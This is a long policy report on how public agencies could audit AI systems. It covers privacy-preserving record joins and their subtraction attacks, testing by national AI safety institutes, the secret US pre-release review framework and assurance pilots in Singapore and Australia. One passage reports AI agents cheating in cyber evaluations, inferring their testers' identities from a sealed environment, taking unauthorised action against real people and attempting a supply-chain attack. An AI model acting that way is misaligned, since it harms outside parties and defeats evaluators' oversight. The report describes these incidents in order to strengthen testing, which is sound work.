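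An agency willing to falsify its column could learn who is on the other side's list much faster. *Learning from Functionality Outputs* (Falzon and Tang, 2025) gives an example in which the attacker assigns three people the values 1, 10 and 100. A total of 110 shows that the people with 10 and 100 are on the other side's list and the person with 1 is not. The numbers become unwieldy for long lists, so Falzon and Tang also wrote a search that rules out whole blocks of people at once. On invented data, the search found every match in a list of one million, along with the value attached to each, in 90 seconds or less. They ran it on a more general protocol that multiplies values from both sides, but their attacks also apply to the simple sum. None of the attacks breaks the encryption or departs from the protocol's steps.

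The documentation for Google's open-source *Private Join and Compute* suggests removing unusual values, stopping if the overlap is too small, or adding noise to the result. The code does none of these. A minimum overlap would not prevent the subtraction attack, because overlaps of 400 and 399 would both pass any sensible threshold.

Limiting the number of runs would help more. The Census Bureau could accept one list per audit and answer once for each group. But an honest office that repeated its audit every quarter might still learn a claimant's group by accident if she were the only one to leave between audits. The bureau could also require a cryptographic proof that every value is either 0 or 1, which would stop the trick with 1, 10 and 100 but not the subtraction. Falzon and Tang recommend combining several defences. They suggest, among other things, that a trusted third party approve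 each list beforehand, but nobody has yet worked out how to build this into Private Join and Compute.

Noise deals with the subtraction more directly, because the office cannot tell whether a count fell because of the missing claimant or the random error. It distorts the results for small groups more. An error of five in the number of correct answers changes the accuracy of a group of 400 by 1.25 percentage points, and that of a group of 40 by 12.5. Noise also requires a limit on runs, because an office could average out the errors by asking the same question many times. Falzon and Tang recovered some values exactly despite noise with a standard deviation of 5, but those values ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, and the same noise would hide a one or a zero much better.

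The noise has to cover N as well as K. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) proposes adding a random number of dummy records to the lists, so that the size of the overlap no longer exposes any one person. Dummies with a value of zero would count as wrong answers and make the model look slightly worse than it is, so the office would have to correct for them.

### The 2026 ban on noise

The Census Bureau may no longer be allowed to use this defence. On 4 June 2026, its parent department, the Department of Commerce, issued *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that bans noise in every statistical product the bureau releases. The bureau must instead publish coarser figures, for example by rounding them or grouping people together, and may withhold figures as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains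 that noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and trustworthy. The bureau counts synthetic data as noise too, so dummy records would probably fall under the ban.

Whether the order would apply to an audit for another agency depends on what counts as dissemination. The Census Bureau says the order covers any information its staff or contractors produce from data protected by Title 13. It exempts outside researchers' reports from the secure centres and employees' own working papers, provided they carry a disclaimer. A one-off research audit could therefore probably use noise. A permanent service run by the bureau looks much more like a product, although the order does not mention answers to a single agency.

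Rounding is a weaker substitute. Rounded to the nearest ten, 400 and 399 look the same but 395 and 394 do not, so an agency that can change its list can shorten it until the rounded figure changes. The protocol would also need changing, since it currently gives both sides the exact N. Grouping people together protects them better but can hide the disparity the audit was meant to find. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, said that coarsening would "reduce the level of detail drastically". He was talking about the data used to draw voting districts, but the bureau accepts that the permitted methods can lose detail on small population groups.

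### Evidence that still comes from the claimant

Google warns that the protocol does not check whether the parties have entered real data. The Census Bureau's side of the calculation is independent of the benefits office, but the office supplies the ones and zeros. If it put a 1 beside every name, it would get a perfect score for every group. This hardly matters if the office only wants to find its own model's faults. But if a vendor is using the result to persuade a buyer that its model is fair, the ones and zeros need an outside check, like any other test record that a vendor supplies.

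The two sides also need a common way of identifying people. Ion and colleagues assumed that their parties already had one and treated finding it as a separate problem. A benefits office and a census may list the same woman under different surnames or addresses, and a claimant without a match drops out of both N and K. If recent immigrants are harder to match than other people, the audit will provide less information about them, and they may be a group the office is especially worried about.

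### Running it on a government cloud

The demonstration's code ran partly on cloud.gov, GSA's hosting platform for federal agencies, and partly on a developer's own computer. xD used a simplified copy of Private-ID, an open-source Facebook library that includes several protocols of this kind. Most of the difficulties the developer reported in xD's *Privacy-preserving model auditing demo* (February 2025) had little to do with cryptography.

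The test area on cloud.gov had too little memory to build the software, and attempts often failed about halfway through. The developer built it on a Mac instead, using a tool that produces programs for the cloud's Linux servers. The library needed the network protocol HTTP/2, which cloud.gov allowed for internal connections but not for outside ones. The developer added a second program to translate between the library and ordinary web requests, and rewrote part of the library to match. These changes meant losing the library's efficient way of streaming data. The developer also had to run two commands to give the translation program explicit permission to connect to the server beside it.

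The obstacles were not severe, since one developer overcame them all. But an agency without such a developer would have been stuck at the first, and the workarounds suited a demonstration better than a regular service, which would also need security approval.

xD used only public data. The demonstration established that the calculation runs on government infrastructure and gives the right kind of answer. It did not test whether the Census Bureau's lawyers would allow confidential records into the system, how well those records would match another agency's, or which of the defences against subtraction would be acceptable.

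### Matching records across borders

The Census Bureau's other trial did not involve an AI model. The UN PET Lab, a United Nations group that tests privacy-enhancing technologies, connected the bureau with Statistics Canada and Istat, the Italian statistics office. The offices wanted to test whether they could match records held in different countries without handing them over. Mitchell describes three planned phases, using open trade data, then synthetic data, then private data.

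The offices used PySyft with mock data and code review, as in the 2024 rehearsal by UK AISI and Anthropic. They could check each result before releasing it. Each office set up its own server. The Census Bureau used cloud.gov, while Statistics Canada and Istat separately used Microsoft's Azure. The UN PET Lab ran a gateway between the servers.

Statistics Canada and Istat completed a join in February 2024, and Statistics Canada and the Census Bureau completed another in May. The analyst on the May join received only the number of matching records, 813. OpenMined's *Bridging Borders, Protecting Privacy* says the software matches census records by fields such as name, date of birth and address, whereas Mitchell's June 2024 slides describe open trade data. Both place the joins in the phase before any private data was used. OpenMined gives no error rate for the matching, so the count is evidence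 that the system ran, but not that it matched the right records.

The project's procedure is more applicable to AI testing than its result. Any joint test by several countries' AI safety institutes would also have difficulty linking governments' computers, as this project did with three. But testing a commercial model requires specialised chips and code that the developer wants to hide, whereas counting matches requires a short program that everyone can read. Mitchell cautioned that many of the tools were still in pre-production development, and that deploying them would mean rethinking how governments set up their digital infrastructure.

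Researchers in Estonia had gone further with real records years before the Census Bureau's trials. In a study completed in 2015, the Estonian Center of Applied Research linked 10 million tax records to education records to see whether students with jobs graduated on time. According to the UK government's *National Statistics, Education and Transport*, a set of case studies, the data stayed encrypted whenever they were outside their owners' storage. Encrypted matching of confidential government data was therefore possible by 2015, at least within one country whose ministries had agreed to it.

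### After February 2025

xD hoped that the Census Bureau would one day offer "Demographic Disparities as a Service", in which trusted partners could bring encrypted results and compare them across groups. There is no public sign that the bureau has built it. The February post promised another on how the audit itself worked, but in June 2026 the news page of xD still listed nothing newer than the February post. The demonstration remains in xD's online toolkit, and its code is public.

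Nobody has explained the silence. The Census Bureau as a whole faced hiring freezes and a backlog of contract approvals in 2025, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Census Bureau Hit With Layoffs as 100 Get Notices in Shutdown* (2025) reported that the bureau lost about 1,500 workers between January and October through a deferred resignation programme. Neither account mentions xD, so any connection is a guess.

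Public updates on the international project have also stopped. OpenMined had expected the synthetic-data phase in 2025, and the partners hoped to include Mexico's statistics office and join data on North American trade. OpenMined's page on the UN PET Lab, which advertises talks from October 2025, mentions neither the synthetic-data phase nor the private-data one. It describes a newer pilot in federated learning, in which each statistics office trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only the changes to the model. That pilot involves AI, but it is meant to build models, not check other people's.

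In June 2026, speakers from Statistics Canada, Statistics Netherlands and the Swiss Federal Statistical Office were due to discuss privacy-enhancing technologies and responsible AI governance at the Government Analysis Function's webinar *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No statistics office appears to have publicly reported using confidential records to audit another agency's AI model.

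The statistics division of the IRS has come closest to a lasting service. It has worked with the Urban Institute, a research organisation, on ways to open tax data to researchers, and together they have developed synthetic tax records and servers that check researchers' results against the real records. Brookings' *Sharing more, protecting more*, written from inside the project, reports that the work has moved beyond a research prototype. Foundations funded the early experiments, and research grants and the IRS division funded later work. The tools might still need significant changes before the Census Bureau could use them, because agencies differ in their computers, security rules and staff. The project's team put much of its effort into training IRS staff, whereas xD relied on successive cohorts of fellows. The team now aims to leave state agencies able to run such systems without outside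 help.

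## What have national AI safety institutes tested, and on what terms?

AI safety institutes have tested many more commercial models than statistics offices have, usually with the developers' permission. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a study for the London defence think tank RUSI. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some on still-unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

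### How a test runs

Developers in both countries take part voluntarily, so a test before release starts with an agreement. UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations. The institute cannot impose its conclusions on them.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out its testing procedure in October 2024. The institute chose models that were likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and planned to test them in up to three stages. The first is automated tests on many subjects, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another one to two weeks testing by hand, inventing new attacks and reading examples of the model's successes and failures. The third stage is for large jumps in capability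 and takes several weeks.

The institute described these stages as an ideal it was still working towards. The first stage is the weak point, because a quick test that misses a danger will not trigger the slower tests that might have found it.

The automated tests include open-ended questions, which a second model grades using a marking guide written by experts. Staff calibrate this grader against human scores. In other tests, the model gets tools and a long task, such as finding a "flag" hidden on a target computer. In red-teaming, specialists probe the model themselves, though they usually try each scenario only once. The slowest method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task using the model versus existing tools such as internet search.

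Throughout, the testers try to get the model's best performance, since a criminal with time and money would do the same. They rewrite prompts, adjust settings, add software tools and sometimes train the model further. UK AISI admitted that it was far from able to claim that it had found the limit of a model's abilities.

The institute then gives its findings to the developer and may publish some of them. It considered the science too young for its tests to serve as certification. The benefits office therefore learns very little about whether a model is safe when a vendor says that UK AISI has tested it.

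### What each form of access allows

The benefits office's login gives it black-box access, which in Hurel and colleagues' scheme comes with basic documentation. An evaluator with this access needs only one failure to show that a model can fail, but will struggle to show that it never does, because nobody can try every prompt.

Ordinary queries also make it hard to measure what a model can do, because it may refuse requests it could fulfil, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. NIST reports that developers frequently give the US centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets the centre measure the underlying capability. Evaluators also need the ordinary version to find out how easily a user could get past the refusals.

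Grey-box access adds a view of some of the model's internal workings, such as its next-word probabilities. It may also let the evaluator fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses.

White-box access gives the evaluator the model's weights, its training data and internal documents, such as the developer's test results and design decisions. With the weights, the evaluator can trace or alter the computation behind an answer. The documents can point to problems the evaluator would not have thought to test for, although they are still the developer's own account. Hurel and colleagues judge that white-box access probably gives the most accurate picture of risk. It also exposes the secrets that double-blind evaluation is meant to protect.

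Developers and evaluators have no agreed minimum for what evaluators should be given. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but the code does not define "sufficient".

### Britain's tests before release

UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. The clearest reported case of a test changing a product came in 2025. According to CEPA, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before release. CEPA probably overstates the danger, since someone who gets past a model's refusals still has to make the weapon.

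In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. According to CEPA, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety, and it published its evaluation within a week. AISI's list of publications says the institute found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on simulated multi-step cyberattacks. CEPA went further and described the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The simulations are evidence of dangerous skill, but they don't establish that the model could break into a working power station with staff defending it. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks from beginning to end.

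UK AISI has since published several reasons to be cautious about its own scores. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that models achieve more when allowed more computing power, so a score depends partly on the limit the evaluator sets. In another experiment, staff put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed test environment. Despite their precautions, the agent identified the institute and one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this may also be able to tell that it is being tested.

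The tests can cause harm. Later in 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it analysed why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. The institute changed how it secures its evaluations and acknowledged that work remained.

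### RUSI's proposals for safer access

Hurel and colleagues looked at the danger from the developer's side. Between October and December 2025, they held three workshops for evaluators, AI companies, security specialists and officials, and they drew on 39 experts in all. They identified seven risks of giving outsiders access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from what the evaluator sees
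- tampering with the model
- discovery of ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen login credentials
- access that continues after the test should have ended

The study's central proposal is a matrix that rates how severe each risk is for each kind of access. A developer could then choose protections to suit the test instead of refusing access altogether. For example, an evaluator that only needs to send prompts would have no access to the weights, and its login would expire when the test finished. The study assigns responsibility for each protection to the developer, the evaluator or both.

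Hurel and colleagues also want the industry to agree on names for levels of access, develop shared security standards and revise both as threats change. They do not try to define sufficient access, so the two sides would still have to negotiate how much the evaluator sees. The severity ratings come from expert judgement, not counts of actual breaches.

Google supported the study, which covers closed models and private or independent evaluators, not government regulators. An institute could still adopt most of the protections. But none of the seven risks involves a model attacking outsiders during a test, as happened at UK AISI. Protection against that would have to restrict the model's access as well as the evaluator's.

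### American agreements and Chinese models

On 5 May 2026, the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release. They allow testing in classified settings and let experts from elsewhere in government take part. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, which the CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Reverses Course Increasing Oversight of AI* identifies as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

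Outsiders can learn little about what the centre found in American models. NIST's list of the centre's news contains only a handful of its evaluations, mostly of Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek and two from Z.ai.

The centre can test these models without permission or negotiation because their developers have published the weights. It can run them on its own machines, remove their safeguards and keep its test questions secret. It gets no internal documents or training data unless the developer publishes those too. It also usually has to wait until the model is released, when anyone can download a copy and later fixes will not reach copies already downloaded.

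UK AISI also tests open-weight models. In July 2026, it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Also in July 2026, a joint British and American assessment found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

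These results can help a government judge how soon dangerous abilities will become freely available, but they would not help the benefits office choose between two models for sorting letters.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which expanded the intelligence agencies' role in testing. It gave officials 60 days to create classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. NIST has only a consultative role.

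The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days for the model. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

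The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but declined to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over the framework with companies at the White House the next day. According to unnamed sources briefed on those meetings and cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release, which would make the results more relevant to the finished product.

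The threshold and the benchmarks are classified, and the government has not published its criteria for trusted partners. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the number of organisations with access at roughly 100. On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

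Critics doubt that the framework is really voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points to events in the weeks after the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had requested this. OpenAI could not launch the model broadly until the administration approved it in July.

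The government imposed the export controls under separate powers, and the order gives it no way to compel a developer. The critics' argument depends on how companies see the risk of refusing. OpenAI's statement shows that it complied with a request, but not that it feared the same treatment as Anthropic. Still, a company that had just seen a competitor lose access to its own market would have good reason to cooperate.

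De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay secret, but she objects to the lack of rules for the review. Companies do not know when the 30 days start, what happens when that period ends or how to appeal. Export controls are a precedent for clearer rules, because the government has long published the technical thresholds that trigger them while keeping its assessment methods classified.

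The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different problem: the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The checkers could hold security clearances, so the government would not have to reveal the benchmarks.

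Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right had also asked for publication by September. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose the kind of early access it had to Mythos.

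### Joint tests between institutes

Two institutes that test the same model may get different scores because the model behaved differently or because their methods differed. The international network of institutes has run joint exercises to find out how much the method matters. After the first two, in November 2024 and February 2025, it concluded that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

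The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from eight countries and the European Commission, but not the United States. The network withheld the models' names because it wanted to study the tests rather than rank products.

UK AISI led the part on cyberattacks. Institutes ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks, starting from the same settings and then changing one at a time. Each agent had ten tries at a task and up to 2.5 million tokens per try. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. An institute that used the same temperature for both could therefore underestimate one of them. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and changing a single tool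 or prompt made little difference.

The result for tokens did not hold for long. UK AISI later found that recent models need large token budgets to show what they can do in cyber tasks, which the 2025 participants had warned might happen with more capable models. A token limit that was generous for one generation of models can lead evaluators to underestimate the next.

Faults in the test environment were a larger problem. The agents ran into bugs in the virtual machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The bugs did not necessarily cause all of those failures, since the tasks could still be solved by other routes, but an evaluator who looked only at the final score would not have known about the bugs.

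Singapore led the other part of the exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information and used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks, and the best result for any language was about 57%. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the rate of safe behavior had reached about 99%. The models, topics and amounts of data differed, so the comparison only suggests that agents are harder to make safe.

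Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and human reviewers checked the grades. The graders disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. If a grader passed 50 of 100 agents and was too lenient in all 23 cases where it disagreed with the humans, the humans would have passed only 27. An agency that relies on a model to grade its tests therefore needs people to check a sample of the grades in each language tested.

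The exercise tested few models and had limited statistical power, so its figures should not be applied to other systems. Its practical advice, which applies more widely, is that evaluators should try different settings on a few tasks before the full test and read the records of what the agent did as well as the score.

### Shared tools

Institutes can avoid some accidental differences in their testing by running the same software. In 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, its open-source framework for writing and running tests. Inspect handles prompts, multi-turn conversations, the tools an agent uses and grading by another model. The institute later published dozens of ready-made tests for it, and software for isolating agents and studying records of their behaviour. In June 2026 it released its Engineering Playbook, which makes public more of the systems behind its evaluations.

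Other governments have used some of this work. The joint exercise on agents used HiBayES, a UK AISI method for estimating how uncertain test scores are, to analyse its cyber results. But if shared test code contains a bug, every institute that runs it may get the same wrong result, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the result is right.

The US centre has also developed a test with Scale AI, a private company that sells AI testing services. Scale released the test, DualChem, on 28 October 2026 under a research agreement with the centre. DualChem contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful purposes. The government chose the subject, and the data is held back so that models cannot train on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

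Scale ran the test on about 30 models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error is about four percentage points, well below the gap between those scores. The models often answered questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

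Scale hopes that DualChem will help agencies assess how much a model would help a novice produce something harmful. The accuracy scores are not enough on their own, because a novice may be unable to follow a correct answer, and some of the answers may be easy to find online. An uplift study with human participants would be better evidence. The US centre published draft guidance on such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

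## What happened when other public agencies piloted AI assurance?

The benefits office's letter-sorting system includes the vendor's software, the office's data and the staff who act on the results, as well as the language model that a safety institute might test. Several governments have tried ways of checking everyday applications like this one, and the most informative trial took place in Singapore.

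### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They brought together 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). About half of the participants came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including Germany, Britain and the United States.

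Most of the 17 applications belonged to companies, including a bank's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients and a recruitment firm's tool for screening job candidates. Others were closer to public services, such as Changi General Hospital's tool for summarising medical reports and a chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia. Nine applications were in full use, seven were in limited release and one was still in testing. Twelve had a person in the workflow.

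The organisers required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the underlying model. Many tests took the two sides a combined 50–100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. The foundation received only patchy figures for computing costs but believes the costs were small.

The organisers did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier for banks and hospitals to take part, but it means the pilot offers lessons only about how to test applications, not about how many passed or how serious their faults were.

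### Choosing what to test

Inaccuracy was a priority concern for 15 of the 17 applications, harmful content for nine, breaches of the rules of a particular industry or organisation for nine, and unfair bias for five.

Some participants made their short list by rating every entry in a standard catalogue of AI risks for their own application. Others ignored the catalogues and began by asking what mattered most to the organisation and the people affected. The foundation found the second method often faster, but organisations that use it may have to justify their choices later. A benefits office would probably need both. Its staff would immediately think of missed appeals, but without a catalogue they might overlook the risk that a claimant could hide instructions to the model in a letter.

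The participants then had to measure each risk numerically, and standard measures can hide important choices. For example, "faithfulness" is a common score for whether a model's answer matches its source. One version passes a statement only if the source supports it, while another passes any statement the source does not contradict. If a model's summary of a claimant's letter said she had two children, and the letter did not mention children, the summary would fail the first version and pass the second.

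Averages can also mislead, because a typical score for summaries gives equal weight to every important fact in the source. A summary of a colonoscopy report may be useless without the number of polyps, yet omitting it would barely lower the score. The foundation therefore wants subject specialists to approve each measure and how testers calculate it.

Changi General Hospital's application extracts facts from a patient's reports and recommends how to monitor the patient afterwards. The testing firm, Softserve, first compared the final output with a specialist's answer. It then added two checks on the steps in between. One compared the extracted facts with the specialist's own list, and the other ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation should follow. When the application got a recommendation wrong, these checks could help show whether it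 had misread the reports or misapplied the guideline. Ordinary scripts could do both checks without a second AI model.

Checks like these need access to the application's intermediate steps, which testers lacked in four of the 17 cases. An agency that wants to run such checks has to make sure its vendor records those steps.

### Finding realistic test data

Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common difficulty and affected 13 of the 17 applications. Testers used ready-made benchmarks for only five, mostly to look for general problems such as toxic language. No public benchmark contains the right answers to questions about a company's internal documents. Even Changi General Hospital, which had years of patient records, needed experts to relabel some of them before a computer could score the results.

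Many testers generated their test data. Guardrails AI worked with staff at Changi Airport to describe typical users of the airport's chatbot, then had a language model write large numbers of questions that such people might ask. Another firm, Verify AI, had a model generate questions from the document that a road-safety chatbot uses to answer drivers. Verify AI's method is quick, but the document is likely to answer the questions drawn from it. Real drivers will also ask about things the document leaves out, which are the questions a chatbot is most likely to answer with invented information.

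Most testers used only a few hundred cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a system handled 300 randomly chosen cases without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

The pilot's report also includes an essay in which Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI greatly underestimates how many prompts it takes to catch a rare failure. The essay gives a figure of about 10,000 prompts to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence, but the correct figure is about 92,000. The chance of seeing a failure with probability p at least once in n independent prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is only 63% when p = 0.0001 and n = 10,000. Only two of the pilot's testers ran tens of thousands of tests or more.

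An agency with a small budget can get more from its test by choosing the cases carefully. If 5% of the benefits office's letters are appeals, a random sample of 300 letters will contain about 15 appeals. A model that recognised all 15 could still miss up to 18% of all appeals. If the office instead collected 300 appeals and the model recognised all of them, that limit would fall to 1%.

### Using one model to grade another

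Testers used a language model to grade the results for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications (the foundation gives both figures). They had little choice when the output was free text and there were many cases, since people cannot read tens of thousands of answers. But the grading model also makes mistakes, which may go unnoticed.

The usual safeguard in the pilot was to have human experts grade a sample, then adjust the AI grader's instructions until its grades agreed well enough with theirs. Leigh Bates of the accountancy firm PwC, which sells testing tools based on this method, writes in another essay that a grader's reasoning is hard to audit. A grader may also favour answers from its own model family, although PwC had not seen this in its own work. The pilot's organisers did not collect results, so they cannot say how often the graders were wrong. In the safety institutes' joint exercise that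 July, AI graders disagreed with human reviewers in about a quarter of cases, so checking a sample is worthwhile.

Some tests do not need a grading model. A short program can check whether a summary contains the right date or amount of money. The benefits office could score its letter-sorting the same way, because each letter has a correct category. It would need a grading model only if the model also wrote replies.

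Specialists still had to choose the risks, label the data, check the graders and interpret the results. The foundation found that organisations underestimated how much of the specialists' time this would take.

### From pilot to accreditation

The pilot led to a permanent "sandbox", which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation opened on 7 July 2025 to continue matching applications with testers. Testing can last up to three months, and some participants can get limited funding. Each project produces a case study or report. Taking part does not give an application regulatory approval.

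By May 2026, the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026). That total equals the pilot's 17 plus the 13 newest case studies, so the sandbox may have added only 13 in its first ten months. More encouragingly, three of the pilot's organisations came back. Changi General Hospital, for instance, brought a different application, a chatbot that helps junior doctors consult clinical guidelines.

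IMDA has also turned the lessons into voluntary guidelines. The draft covered four risks, and IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* now covers a fifth, bias in decisions. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026).

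The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that some participants had asked for standards so that two firms testing the same system would reach the same result. The pilot provided little evidence on whether two firms would do so. Most applications had a single tester, and of the two firms that tested Changi Airport's chatbot, one simulated ordinary users while the other attacked it.

The AI Verify Foundation's latest step is a scheme to accredit testers, which it announced on 18 May 2026. It has since named the first accredited firms. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that it does not guarantee the safety of any system an accredited firm has tested, and that a test does not cover later changes to the system.

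### Australia's self-assessment

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) tried a form that officials fill in about their own AI projects. Between September and November 2024, 21 agencies volunteered to use a draft, then called the AI assurance framework. According to DTA's *Findings and recommendations*, an official explained the project's purpose and rated its risks in the first three of the form's 11 sections. If every risk was low, a senior manager could approve the project at that point. If any risk was medium or high, the official had to complete the other eight sections, which covered matters such as fairness, privacy and testing, and obtain a legal review.

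DTA was testing whether officials could use the form. It was not testing the AI systems or setting out to judge what officials wrote, so a vendor's unsupported claim of 94% accuracy could end up in an assessment without anyone checking it.

The agencies reported 43 assessments, according to DTA's *Context, data and rationale*. Of these, 22 ended after the third section and 14 went further. The agencies did not specify the type of the other seven. Only two projects had a high-risk rating. None of the 14 longer assessments got through the legal review or reached the end, even though DTA extended the pilot from two months to three.

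DTA received 23 survey responses from 16 agencies. In nearly 90% of them, filling in the form took five working days or less, and about half of the assessments involved no more than four people. One assessment took more than 20 working days and involved over 20 officials. These figures are a poor guide to the time and staff needed to assess a risky project, since no agency finished assessing one. Half of the responses were also unclear about how long the whole process took, as opposed to the form.

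The most common complaint, made in 43% of responses, was that the risk ratings were difficult. Officials had to rate each risk as it would stand after any safeguards, which meant judging both the danger and how well the safeguards would work. Participants also said that some officials "don't know what they don't know" about AI. This is a serious problem because low-risk projects can skip most of the form's questions, and DTA acknowledges that officials may have given some risky projects a low rating.

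Legal teams wanted to know exactly what they were approving, and usually needed at least several weeks for their review. Some agencies would have had to pay for outside advice. Other participants complained that the form duplicated checks they already made.

Officials still found the form useful. In about two-thirds of responses, they said it had identified risks that existing processes would have missed, and in about four in ten, they said it had led to changes in the project. These are the judgements of the participants themselves, who had all volunteered.

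DTA (2025) published its findings on 17 November 2025, a year after the pilot ended, and renamed the form an "impact assessment tool" to make clear that it adds to existing checks rather than replacing them. DTA proposed making assessments mandatory, with some flexibility for agencies that have their own processes. It also planned to ask for risk ratings before safeguards and to clarify what lawyers must review. It found little case for a central body to oversee high-risk projects, but two high-risk projects are too few to settle the question.

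The revised guidance from DTA (2025) followed in December. Under it, agencies should name an officer to complete each assessment and at least one person accountable for how the agency uses the system. Both can come from within the agency.

### The American platform

The US General Services Administration (GSA) runs its own tests on a model before adding it to USAi, the shared federal platform. GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a free "evaluation suite". By June 2026, more than 25 agencies were using it and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026).

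GSA's agreement with the NIST testing centre, now called CAISSI, is meant to improve the tests. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), published on 18 March, sets out plans for guidelines for assessing systems before use and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. GSA says the centre will also help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal work, and that the two will write checklists for other agencies.

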